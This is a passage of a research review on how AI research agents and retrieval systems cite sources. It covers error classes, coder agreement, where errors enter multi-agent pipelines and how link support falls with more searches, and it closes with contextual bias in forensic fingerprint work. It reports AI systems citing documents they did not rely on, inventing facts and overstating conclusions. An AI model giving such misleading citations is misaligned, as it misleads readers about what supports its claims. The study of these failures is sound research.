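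The other problem is implied support. In one case, a source describes training data for an "intent classifier", and the citing sentence mentions "user questions". The researchers accepted this because an intent classifier works on what users ask. Three of eight models also classified it as acceptable, and five classified it as an error. Under the limit on inferences given above, it is acceptable because the link follows from the meaning of the term.

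Some cited sources report somebody else's finding, such as a review article that summarizes a trial. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) counts these citations as minor errors because the cited article is not the original source. Under the definition of support used here, the review does support the claim. It is unsuitable only if the claim needs the original source, as a precise figure for a drug's side effects might.

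### A worked example

Suppose a system is answering a question about falls in old age and reads this invented abstract:

> We followed 412 women aged 65 to 80 for three years. Among women who had never broken a bone, 18% of those who walked at least an hour a day had a fall, compared with 27% of those who walked less. Among women who had broken a bone, the daily walkers fell slightly more often. Walking for half an hour may also be linked to fewer falls, but too few women walked that amount to be sure. We did not assign women to walk, so healthier women may simply have walked more.

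The system also reads a guideline stating that balance training reduces the number of falls by about a quarter. It then writes six sentences that all cite the study. The last also cites the guideline.

| Sentence | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 65 to 80 who walk at least an hour a day are less likely to fall. | Misinterpretation: dropped qualifier | The result held only for women who had never broken a bone |
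| In women who have never broken a bone, walking an hour a day cuts the risk of a fall from 27% to 18%. | Misinterpretation: correlation read as cause | "Cuts" makes walking the cause, but healthier women may have walked more |
| Walking half an hour a day is also linked to fewer falls. | Overstated certainty | The claim matches the abstract once "may" and "to be sure" are gone |
| Among women who had never broken a bone, daily walkers fell less often, so more footpaths would mean fewer hip fractures. | Inference beyond the source | The finding is correct, but the study did not look at footpaths or hip fractures |
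| Balance training reduces falls by about a quarter. | Misattribution | The claim is in the guideline, and the study did not examine balance training |
| Among women who had never broken a bone, the share who fell was a third lower in daily walkers, which beats the quarter achieved by balance training. | Sources wrongly combined | Both figures are correct, but the study counts women who fell and the guideline counts falls |

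The sentence about balance training shows why coders need a record of what the system read. The claim is true, and the system had a good source for it. Without the record, a coder would see only that the cited study has nothing on balance training and could not rule out that the system had made the claim up.

If the researchers had concluded in the abstract that walking prevents falls, the sentence with "cuts" would get a different label. The source would then support the causal claim, and the error would be an unsuitable source, because a study that only observes people is too weak to establish the cause. The reader gets the same unreliable claim in both cases, but the system has to read more carefully to avoid the first error and choose better sources to avoid the second.

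### Claims with several errors

The claim "Half an hour's walk a day prevents falls in older people" has at least three errors. It applies a finding about women to men as well, treats a correlation as a cause, and leaves out the uncertainty about half-hour walks.

Sarol and colleagues allow one label for each citation. They rank their categories by seriousness, with contradictions of the source at the top and misquoted numbers much lower, and coders choose the highest category that applies. This keeps the counts simple but leaves out any less serious errors in the same citation. A fixed ranking can also misjudge harm, because a misquoted dose gets the same rank as a misquoted conference attendance figure, though it matters far more.

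Giving each faulty citation a single label can miss errors. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which covers 46 studies of citations in medical writing by people, gives an idea of how many. Many of the studies recorded only the first error in each faulty citation. The five that counted every error found an average of 1.15 per faulty citation, so counting only the first would have missed about 13% of the total. The share may differ for AI answers, especially if their sentences contain more claims.

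The best solution is to record every error and use the ordered tests to choose the main one. The sentence about half an hour's walk still differs from the abstract after the coder removes the words about certainty, so its main error is misinterpretation, with overstated certainty as an additional label. A claim counts once toward the number of faulty claims, however many labels it has. Otherwise a system could seem to get less accurate just because coders had become more thorough.

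Severity and source quality also belong in their own columns. Baethge and Jergas repeat an early study's example of a minor error, a reference to "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A major error from the same study was a confident statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, citing sources that did not mention the disorder. The "unsuitable source" category covers only sources that are reported correctly, so when a system misreads a weak source, the coder records misinterpretation as the main error and notes the weakness separately. Seo and colleagues likewise score the choice of source and the accuracy of the report separately.

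### How published schemes differ

Leung and colleagues designed their scheme for developers who want to know which part of a retrieval system to repair. It has sixteen types of error in four stages: splitting documents into passages, retrieving the passages, re-ranking them and generating the answer. Eight of the types cover errors made before the model writes anything, so the scheme is far more detailed about missing evidence than the nine classes.

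However, Leung and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer and don't check its citations. A correct answer with a wrong citation therefore passes, and their scheme has no type for misattribution or a wrong page. It also has no type for overstated certainty, and it leaves out unsuitable sources because it excludes faults in the documents themselves. Its "misinterpretation" type covers any misuse of retrieved text except errors in numbers and the order of events, which have their own types.

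An automatic classifier applied the scheme to 832 wrong answers and labeled 178 as misinterpretation and only 34 as fabricated content. This is consistent with misreading being a larger problem than fabrication when systems use retrieval. But the classifier chose the same error type as human annotators only 40.3% of the time, so the ratio is a rough indication at best.

Magesh and colleagues use a single category, "misgrounded", for factually correct answers whose citations misinterpret a source or point to an inapplicable one. It covers at least three of the nine classes: misinterpretation, misattribution and unsuitable source. If an answer is false because the system misread a case, they label it incorrect and do not assess its citations. The "misgrounded" category is adequate for counting unreliable answers, which was their purpose, but not for finding out what went wrong.

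Magesh and colleagues list contributing causes separately, and their list shows that the single category combines errors with different causes. Reasoning errors, such as misreading a relevant passage, contributed to 61% of the hallucinated answers from Westlaw's tool but only 28% of those from Lexis+ AI. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was poor retrieval, at 47%. An answer could have several causes, and the researchers had to infer them because the companies do not disclose exactly which text the model receives.

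Sarkar and colleagues instead propose categories of support, including direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that depends on added assumptions. They gave four commercial systems a report about a fictional company, Acme, and asked for its revenue. One system repeated the figure of $847.2 million, one quoted it with some of the surrounding words, and one rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth rephrased it in a way that assumed "revenue" meant "total revenue". An ordinary check would pass all four answers, but a reader has more reason to verify the fourth because it relies on an assumption.

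Such distinctions could help readers decide which supported claims to examine, but they do not cover errors. Sarkar and colleagues present them as a research plan and have no labeled data yet. The distinctions also do not settle how to treat a claim that depends on several passages or documents.

The scheme by Liu, Zhou and colleagues is the closest to the nine classes in how it treats misreadings. They replaced a general "misinterpretation" category from earlier work with two specific ones, one for claims broader than the source and one for claims narrower than it. *SEVA* (2026), which describes an AI system for checking claims against sources, lists similar errors: changed numbers, added or removed negation, inflated scope, shifted dates, swapped entities and fabrication. Neither scheme has a category for correlation read as cause or for overstated certainty. Both compare a claim with one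 piece of text, so neither can distinguish misattribution from invention.

*How Are Citations Wrong?* also reports how well AI models classify these errors. The researchers gave eight models 1,453 citations to classify, and most of the incorrect ones had been distorted on purpose. They scored the models with macro-F1, which averages performance over the categories and has a maximum of 100. Every model scored above 89 at separating correct citations from incorrect ones, but the best scored only 60 at naming the type of error. Deliberate distortions may be easier or harder to classify than natural errors. Even so, a checker that detects unsupported claims well may not classify them well.

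### Whether two coders agree

A classification is of little use if the label depends on who applies it. The standard test is to have two people code the same claims independently and compare their labels. Raw agreement is misleading, because two coders who both call nearly everything "supported" will agree often by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agree only as often as they would by chance.

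Suppose two coders judge 100 citation pairs. Both mark 70 as supported and 10 as unsupported. They disagree on the other 20, and each coder marks half of those as supported. They therefore agree on 80% of the pairs. Each coder used "supported" 80 times and "unsupported" 20 times, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each coder had used both labels equally often, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. Kappas from samples with different shares of faulty citations are therefore not directly comparable.

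By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement, and most published schemes fall in that range. Magesh and colleagues report 0.77 for three labels on 48 answers, and Hirsch and colleagues report 0.71 for six labels on 50 sentences. The average was 0.73 across seven of the studies that Baethge and Jergas reviewed. Liu, Zhou and colleagues obtained 0.76 for their ten labels on a sample of 15 citations and 0.63 on a sample of 49. The 0.76 is very uncertain because one disagreement among 15 citations changes the raw agreement by almost seven percentage points.

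Coders can also agree on a wrong label. A machine learning expert reviewed the labels on which Liu, Zhou and colleagues' two annotators had agreed, and confirmed all of them in the larger sample but only 83.3% in the smaller one.

No one has tested the nine classes in this way. A test would need a written guide with examples, two coders who had not helped write it, and a sample with enough claims in each class. Some classes will be rare, so the researchers would have to search for extra examples or construct them. They should calculate one kappa for whether the source supports the claim and another for the class of error, since coders may agree well on the first question and poorly on the second. A table of which classes the coders confuse would show where the guide needs a clearer rule. Coders would be most likely to confuse a dropped qualifier with overstated certainty, and correlation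 read as cause with inference beyond the source. After revising the guide, the researchers would need to measure agreement again on new claims, because the coders would already have discussed the old ones.

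## Where in the system the errors arise

Errors of the same class can arise at different points in the system. If an answer drops a qualifier, the model that wrote the answer may have omitted it, or may have worked from a summary that had already left it out. A developer needs to know which happened, because a better writing model can't restore a qualifier that was missing from its input.

### Queries, searches and selection

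An agent can lose part of the question before it reads anything. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan et al., 2026) examined how six deep research agents planned their searches, read the results and summarized them. In one example, a user asks for full-time jobs and the agent's plan ignores "full-time". OpenAI's agent left about 4% of users' conditions unaddressed, and an open-source agent from Salesforce left 28%. Both figures come from 100 questions that the researchers chose for their difficulty, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary use. An agent that loses a condition may find accurate pages about a slightly different question. If it presents them as an answer to the user's question, the result is a misinterpretation.

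The search itself can also fail. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a search tool and a tool for opening pages, and had GPT-5 review the logs. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, GPT-5 found vague or badly aimed queries in 47 of MiroThinker-30B's 100 tasks and 41 of GPT-5-mini's 100. On another set, GPT-5-mini stopped searching too early in 75 of 100 tasks. Websites also blocked MiroThinker in 392 of its 4,666 steps on BrowseComp.

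When the best page never reaches the model, the likely citation errors are missing evidence and an unsuitable source, which the agent cites because it found nothing better. An agent can avoid both errors by reporting that it found nothing. The counts by Yu and colleagues therefore measure how often searches go wrong, but not how often they lead to bad citations.

An agent must also choose among the passages it has found. Zhan and colleagues grouped retrieved passages by content and found that, among the groups most relevant to the question, agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. They interpret this as a preference for information that many pages repeat. Such a preference would make it easy to overlook a single study that contradicts ten similar articles. However, some of the gap may arise because the researchers counted a group as used if the agent relied on any passage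 in it, and a large group has more passages that could qualify.

### Reading the pages

A search engine returns a short snippet for each page, and an agent can answer from the snippets without opening any pages. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. With its usual web search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, opened no pages in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. In one test, dated August 2026, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had taken over in March. If the article names Chriss as CEO, it supports the claim, and the error is the use of an unsuitable source.

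The researchers then gave seven model configurations the same fixed search results. Answers were out of date in 6.4% of cases where the model opened no page and 1.3% of cases where it cited a page it had opened. The weakest model also opened the fewest pages, so part of this difference may reflect the models' general ability. In a more direct test with 50 outdated claims about sports, gemma-4-31b accepted 14 when it had to find the right page itself and none when the researchers put that page in its prompt.

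How often a model skips pages also depends on the search tool. Luna skipped them in only 9.9% of cases with the fixed results. Skipping may be common in longer reports, since *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

A model can misread the evidence even when it has the right page. The small model qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49 outdated sports claims with the page in its prompt. Walters and colleagues looked inside three models as they answered questions about football transfers. Both prompts for each player included a list of facts that named the old club, but only one included the player's current page. When qwen3-8b gave the old club despite having the page, the page had still influenced its processing. The new club was ahead partway through, but the old one overtook it in the final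 layers. The analysis doesn't establish what caused this reversal.

### Passing notes and writing the report

In a system with several agents, the model that writes the report may receive little of the original pages. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which are all open-source systems. They ran each system on 20 research questions and recorded what every agent received and wrote.

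GPT-5 mini checks each agent's sentences only against that agent's own inputs and gives each sentence that fails one of four labels. A researcher agent that accurately repeats a false summary has made no error, because the fault lies with the agent that wrote the summary.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs do not fully support the sentence | An exact statistic with a citation to a source that does not contain it |
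| Uncited input reliance | The sentence depends on a passage that had no citation | A sentence about investment models that cites an article, although part of it came from an uncited note |
| Uncited output | The inputs had citations, but the sentence has none | A statement from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter, without the citation that was in the notes |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence has citations but lacks some that it needs | Figures from one World Bank document, with a citation to another |

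To trace a faulty sentence in the final report, the researchers first test whether the agent that wrote it introduced an error. If not, they test the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and continue this way until they find an error or reach an original document.

In AI-Q, 200 of the 236 errors in final reports (84.7%) began at the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. Another 35 began at the researcher agents and one at the searcher. About 31% of all the errors were hallucinations, and nearly all the rest were citation mistakes. The orchestrator's errors had almost the same mix, with 30% hallucinations.

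AI-Q's researchers made mistakes more often than its orchestrator, which these figures don't show. In a separate sample of each agent's sentences, the researchers, which ran on a much smaller model, made mistakes in 70.8% and the orchestrator in 30.9%. Much of what the researchers write never reaches the report. The tracing method also undercounts their errors because it works backward from the end of the process and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error.

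The 84.7% also includes errors other than misleading citations. Nearly half of the orchestrator's errors (48%) were sentences with no citation, which make a report harder to check but don't send a reader to a source that fails to support the claim. The "hallucination" label is also broad, since it covers both invented content and misinterpretation.

In MS-Agent, 52.6% of errors began at the orchestrator and the rest at the agent that drafts the report. Almost all the orchestrator's errors involved citations, and some reports cited codes for internal notes that a reader could not open. In TrajectoryKit, every traced error began at the orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit uses a small model for every job, while the other two systems give the orchestrator a stronger one. Hirsch and colleagues therefore suspect that a model's ability affects the type of error more than the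 arrangement of agents does, but they have not tested this by swapping models within one system.

Agents that handled one document at a time were the most reliable. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 3.8% of the excerpts it took from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sentences where it summarized several pages together. Copying an excerpt is easier than writing a summary, which may explain part of the gap. But MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had mistakes in only 0.9% of sentences, so combining pages may be harder than summarizing one, though different models wrote the two sets of summaries.

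Once an error enters the notes, later agents can make it look better supported or harder to check. In one AI-Q run, the searcher summarized articles about a new US Space Force office for activity between the Earth and the Moon. It added that the office would put tracking data into joint databases, which none of the articles stated. A researcher repeated the claim with links to two of the articles, and the orchestrator put it in the report with three links, all to real articles about the Space Force's work. In another run, a researcher invented a scheduling feature for Google's cloud software, along with commands for it. The orchestrator turned this into a vaguer recommendation that kept the link to Google's documentation but left out the invented commands, which a reader could have looked up.

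Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the notes from AI-Q's researchers with excerpts from the pages they cited. The other told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Citation recall, the share of sentences that their citations support, rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the first change and 69.6% with the second. Report quality did not change noticeably. But the standard errors are between three and four percentage points, so these gains of about five points could be due to chance. A question-by-question comparison might settle this, but Hirsch and colleagues do not report one.

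The instruction also changed the mix of the orchestrator's errors. Sentences without citations fell from 48% to 13% of the total. Subtracting the published shares shows that the other two kinds of citation mistake rose from about 22% to 47%, and hallucinations from 30% to 40%. The orchestrator was better at adding citations than at choosing the right ones. These percentages are shares of what was probably a smaller total, so the number of hallucinations may not have risen.

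All these percentages depend on GPT-5 mini's labels, which matched human labels for 76% of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q, so small differences between agents mean little.

### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

Even with accurate notes, the model writing the report can draw too firm a conclusion from them. Singha Roy and colleagues call this *smoothing*. In their example, a report concludes that an image-generation method that treats pieces of an image like words looks more promising than the established diffusion approach. A paper it cites found that people preferred images from the newer method, but a table in the same paper shows an older diffusion model scoring higher on a standard test. In the terms used here, smoothing can be overstated certainty, a dropped qualifier or missing evidence.

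To measure smoothing, the researchers had one model search the cited documents for evidence for each conclusion and another search for evidence against it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially misleading. On four sets of questions, 25–27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 85–93% from Gemini Deep Research. A model told to look for objections will usually find some, so the scores are better for comparing systems than for estimating how many conclusions a careful reader would reject.

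### Citations added to an answer that already exists

A model can also write a sentence from memory and then look for a document to cite. Wallat and colleagues, who distinguish correct citations from faithful ones, call this *post-rationalization*. A system that finds its citations only after writing the answer works this way by design. Wallat and colleagues asked whether it also happens when a model writes the answer and citations together.

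Researchers tested Command R+, a model trained to cite retrieved documents, on questions that people had typed into a search engine. When asked who played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two relevant documents. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of an unrelated passage on Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, put it among the retrieved documents and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage alongside the two original documents. The passage doesn't mention *Rocky*, so the model seems to have cited it only because it contained the name.

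The result depended on which document the researchers planted the words in. The model cited the altered document in 116 of 936 cases (12%) when the document came from an unrelated question, in 273 of 476 (57%) when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and in 290 of 525 (55%) when the model had already cited it for another statement.

The 57% is the share of planted documents that the model cited in one condition. The paper bases its headline claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness on this figure, but the figure doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also excludes the roughly one-third of cases in which the original statement did not reappear in the new answer. Nor does the experiment show that the answer came from memory, because Command R+ could have learned the actor's name from the two relevant documents and then cited every document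 that contained it.

As a check, the researchers gave the model only the altered document. It produced the original statement in 14–21% of cases, so most of these documents were not enough to answer the question. It produced the statement in only 30–43% of cases when given just the documents it had originally cited. Its wording apparently varies a lot whenever the documents change, which makes comparisons between runs less certain.

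*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison without planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers inserted four words from that answer into a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. Planted words drew the citation to the altered document in 9–15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier 57%, because the model had to give exactly one citation per sentence and so could not cite the planted document alongside others, as Command R+ had done.

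The comparison without planted words mattered most for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. If any citation of such a document counted, the model cited it in 79–90% of cases after planting. Without planting, the figure was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen documents that the model had cited.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (*Cited but Unused*, 2026) tested more directly whether an answer came from memory. They changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that relied on the passages would give the changed fact, while one that relied on memory would give the original. Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims based on the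 passages.

These rates depend on how implausible the false date was. For one model, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% when they moved dates by more than a century. Citing the altered passage for the correct date is still an error, even though it may be sensible to ignore a passage that puts an event in the wrong century.

Abbas and colleagues also found that a program for checking whether a passage supports a claim could not tell which claims the model had made from memory and which it had based on the passages. They argue that such checks are bound to fail because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. The argument is good for ordinary documents, which usually agree with the model's memory. In this experiment, however, the cited passages gave a different date from the claim, so a competent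 checker should have rejected them. The failure is evidence that this checker was weak, not that every checker would miss the problem.

An agent can keep fairly well to the documents it retrieved and still confuse them when it adds citations. Zhan and colleagues found misattribution in 21% of claims from Salesforce's agent and 7% of claims from OpenAI's. But a smaller share of the Salesforce agent's claims had no support in anything it had retrieved (11%, against 15% for OpenAI's).

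### Working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined result of all these steps. Fourteen models wrote research reports using web search, and a program split the reports into sentences and paired them with their citations. Three checks then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. A language model did the last two checks.

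For the 11 commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic. The cited pages supported the models' claims much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers call this measure "factual accuracy", but a claim may still be true even if the cited page doesn't support it.

They also limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to different numbers of tool calls, such as searches. The table gives the percentage of claims that passed the support check.

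| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, but at every limit at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only about 9 between 10 and 100, and 20 between 100 and 150.

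Two features of the method could make support look lower than it is. First, a claim fails the support check if the page contradicts it or does not contain it, or if the judge is uncertain. Contradicted and missing claims are real failures of support, but some of the uncertain ones may be supported. Second, the judge for the topic check saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, and Onweller and colleagues do not state whether this limit also applied to the support check. If it did, the judge would have failed claims whose evidence came later on the page.

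The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often intend this, but the passage may begin with a general introduction or the model's own conclusion, which the cited page was never meant to support, so the program can count too many errors. Another rule can make it count too few, because a claim passes if the page is merely "consistent" with it.

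The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions Onweller and colleagues mention. The share of questions for which each model produced a report with valid citations is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, and no whole number out of 130 gives either figure. The simplest explanation is that each model answered 30 questions. In that case, the open-source model Pixtral Large, at 16.7%, produced only five reports with valid citations.

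The paper does not report how many questions or claims it used to test search limits. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two calls could mean that 11 of 14 claims were supported, but a larger sample could give the same figure. Claude Opus 4.6's steady decline is unlikely to be pure chance, but the exact size of either model's drop is uncertain.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that models confuse facts when they combine too many sources. AI-Q's searcher did worse when it summarized several pages together, which fits this explanation. However, Singha Roy and colleagues found almost no relationship within a given system between the number of documents a report cited and how much it smoothed its conclusions. Smoothing is only one kind of error, so both results can be right.

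Longer searches may also produce longer and more detailed reports. A model limited to two calls might make a few safe claims, while the same model with 150 calls might make many specific ones. The number of supported claims could then rise even as their share of all claims fell. To separate this effect from overload, researchers could fix the claims a report has to make and vary only how many pages the model reads.

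## How irrelevant context changes the reading of evidence

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help identifying it. An FBI computer compared the print with millions on file and returned 20 candidates. One was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and an FBI examiner concluded that the print was his. A second examiner, a unit chief and a court-appointed expert agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in jail before Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and a court released Mayfield.

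The case is a standard example of *contextual bias*, which occurs when irrelevant information changes how somebody reads evidence. The Office of the Inspector General of the US Department of Justice found that the examiners did not know Mayfield was a Muslim when they made the identification. They learned this later, along with the fact that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. The Inspector General concluded that this information probably made them less willing to reconsider. One examiner conceded that the laboratory might have caught the error if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing machine advertisements.

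Green's first mistake began with a real resemblance, since ten features of the print from Madrid were broadly consistent with both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's. Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database, so the computer could not find him, but it found an unusually *close non-match*, a print from a different person that looks very much like the one in question. A search of a huge database is designed to find such prints. Ken Smith, an examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications, told the Office of the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 of them, all but one involving a candidate from a computer search.

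Mayfield's print then began to influence how Green read the Madrid print. Green had marked seven features for the computer before he saw any candidates, so a record of his first reading survived. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of the seven to fit it better. Daoud's prints later showed that Green's first reading had been right about four of those five. He also marked five new features that do not exist on Daoud's finger, which raised the number of apparent similarities from 10 to 15. The Inspector General calls this "circular reasoning". Mayfield's print was relevant to the comparison, but it had no bearing on what was visible in the Madrid print.

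The Inspector General also blamed the examiners for relying on tiny details such as pores, for accepting similarities that were too unclear to count, and for explaining away differences. For example, the whole upper left of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's, and the examiners attributed this to a separate touch, perhaps by someone else. Finally, when the Spanish laboratory reported on April 13 that the prints did not match, the FBI repeated that it was certain without first asking the laboratory for its reasons.

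Reviewers disagreed about two other possible causes. Several of the seven fingerprint experts on a panel convened by the FBI blamed the pressure of a famous case, and some also thought that knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later checks. The Inspector General was not persuaded that pressure was a cause, because Green had searched for seven other prints from the same investigation without identifying anyone. The Inspector General also did not find enough evidence that the FBI's checking procedure had contributed, partly because the court's expert, who was under no pressure to agree with FBI colleagues, reached the same conclusion. That argument is weak because the court's expert knew what the FBI had decided, and the unit chief admitted that this knowledge had biased his own review.

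### Experiments with fingerprint examiners

Experiments can show how often context changes a decision, which a single case can't, but examiners may be more careful when they know they are being tested. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) avoided this in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* by getting consent months in advance and testing five experts during their normal work. Each expert received a pair of fingerprints that he or she had declared a match in a real case in 2000. A colleague falsely said that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid investigation, and asked the expert to ignore this and judge only the prints.

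Only one of the five still called the prints a match. Three said they definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experts, who heard no story, had confirmed that all five pairs were matches.

The experiment had no control group of examiners who looked at their old cases again without the story, and some might have changed their minds anyway. A second experiment, by Dror and Charlton (2006), gives a rough idea of how often that happens. Six experts each re-judged eight pairs from their own past cases, some of them with information such as a suspect's confession. According to *Fingerprints, Experts and Emotions*, a blog post about the research, two-thirds of the experts contradicted themselves at least once. In total, though, they changed only six of their 48 decisions, or 12.5%. Changes were more common when the context conflicted with the earlier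 decision, although six changes are too few to measure the difference.

If examiners change 12.5% of their decisions whatever the context, the probability that at least four out of five would do so by chance is only about one in 900. The Madrid story therefore probably influenced the first group, assuming that their pairs were no harder than those in the second experiment. But the story was an extreme case because it practically gave the examiners the answer, so the result may not apply to the kind of information they receive every day.

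Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, studied how the order of candidates in a computer's list affects fingerprint examiners. They gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each (55,200 comparisons) and varied the position of the matching print. Examiners were more likely to wrongly identify a candidate near the top of a list than one near the bottom. A candidate's position can reasonably guide where an examiner looks first, but it does not change how similar the two prints are.

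Context seems to matter most when the evidence is unclear. In an earlier experiment by Dror's group, 27 students judged 96 pairs of fingerprints, some after reading about violent crimes and seeing photographs of victims. The stories and photographs made no difference when the prints were clear. When the prints were ambiguous, students called 47% of pairs a match with no story, 58% with the violent stories, and 66% when the words "guilty" and "same" also flashed briefly on the screen. But everyone went through the conditions in the same order, beginning with no story, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the increase.

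Stevenage and Bennett (2017), in *A Biased Opinion*, gave participants a DNA test result along with the fingerprints they were comparing. On harder comparisons, a misleading DNA result could reduce accuracy and a correct one could improve it. Both effects come from a tendency to rely on other evidence when the prints are difficult to compare.

Some experiments find no effect. In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024), expert fingerprint examiners and students received different amounts of information about a case before they compared fingerprints and shoe prints. Hiding the case information made no detectable difference, and neither did removing only the irrelevant parts. The experts were better than the students at comparing fingerprints but no better at the similar task of comparing shoe prints. The researchers warn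 against drawing conclusions about examiners from experiments on students. *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, 2009) found a bias in people without training, who made 46 errors, compared with four by the experts.

In 2019, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project reviewed 29 studies covering 14 forensic disciplines. According to a summary published by CSAFE, a US research center for forensic statistics, one study tested whether the clothes found with a skeleton affected anthropologists' judgment of its sex. Others compared the usual practice of giving analysts one suspect's hair with giving them hairs from several people, as in a police line-up. Cooper and Meterko concluded that even experienced examiners can be susceptible to bias. They recommended withholding unnecessary information, using several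 comparison samples, and not telling analysts what earlier analysts decided.

### Whether context makes examiners less accurate

The review also found serious problems in the research. Samples were often too small, some researchers used statistical tests whose assumptions did not hold, and none of the researchers explained how they had randomly assigned people to groups. Curley, Munro and colleagues build on these criticisms in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*. They accept that context can influence examiners but doubt that anyone knows how much it does in real laboratories.

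A biased decision is not necessarily wrong, and some studies measure only whether people disagree. For example, Dror and Hampikian (2011) took a mixed DNA sample from a rape case in which one of the attackers had testified against another man. The original analysts, who knew about the testimony, concluded that the man could have contributed to the mixture. When 17 other analysts examined the same data without knowing about the testimony, 12 excluded him, four called the result inconclusive and only one agreed with the original analysts. Nobody knows for certain who was right. The study also had no comparison group of new analysts who were told about the testimony, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between laboratories.

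In an experiment by Searston, Tangen and Eva, which Curley and colleagues describe, people were more likely to declare a match when the crime was serious, but their overall accuracy did not change. This can happen if people become readier to say "match". Suppose an examiner judges 100 pairs of fingerprints from the same finger and 100 from different fingers. Without context, the examiner correctly matches 80 of the first group and wrongly matches 10 of the second, which makes 170 correct decisions. After hearing that the crime was a murder, the examiner correctly matches 85 and wrongly matches 15. The total is still 170 correct decisions, but wrong matches have risen by half. Unchanged accuracy is therefore little reassurance when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

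A stronger argument against hiding context is that context can be informative. Police usually have reasons for suspecting someone, so most of the pairs that reach a laboratory probably match. An examiner who leans toward "match" in unclear cases may therefore be right more often. Context also helps examiners decide which samples to test and which tests to use. The forensic scientists Norah Rudin and Keith Inman argue that an examiner who knows nothing about the case may run tests that are useless or even lead to injustice.

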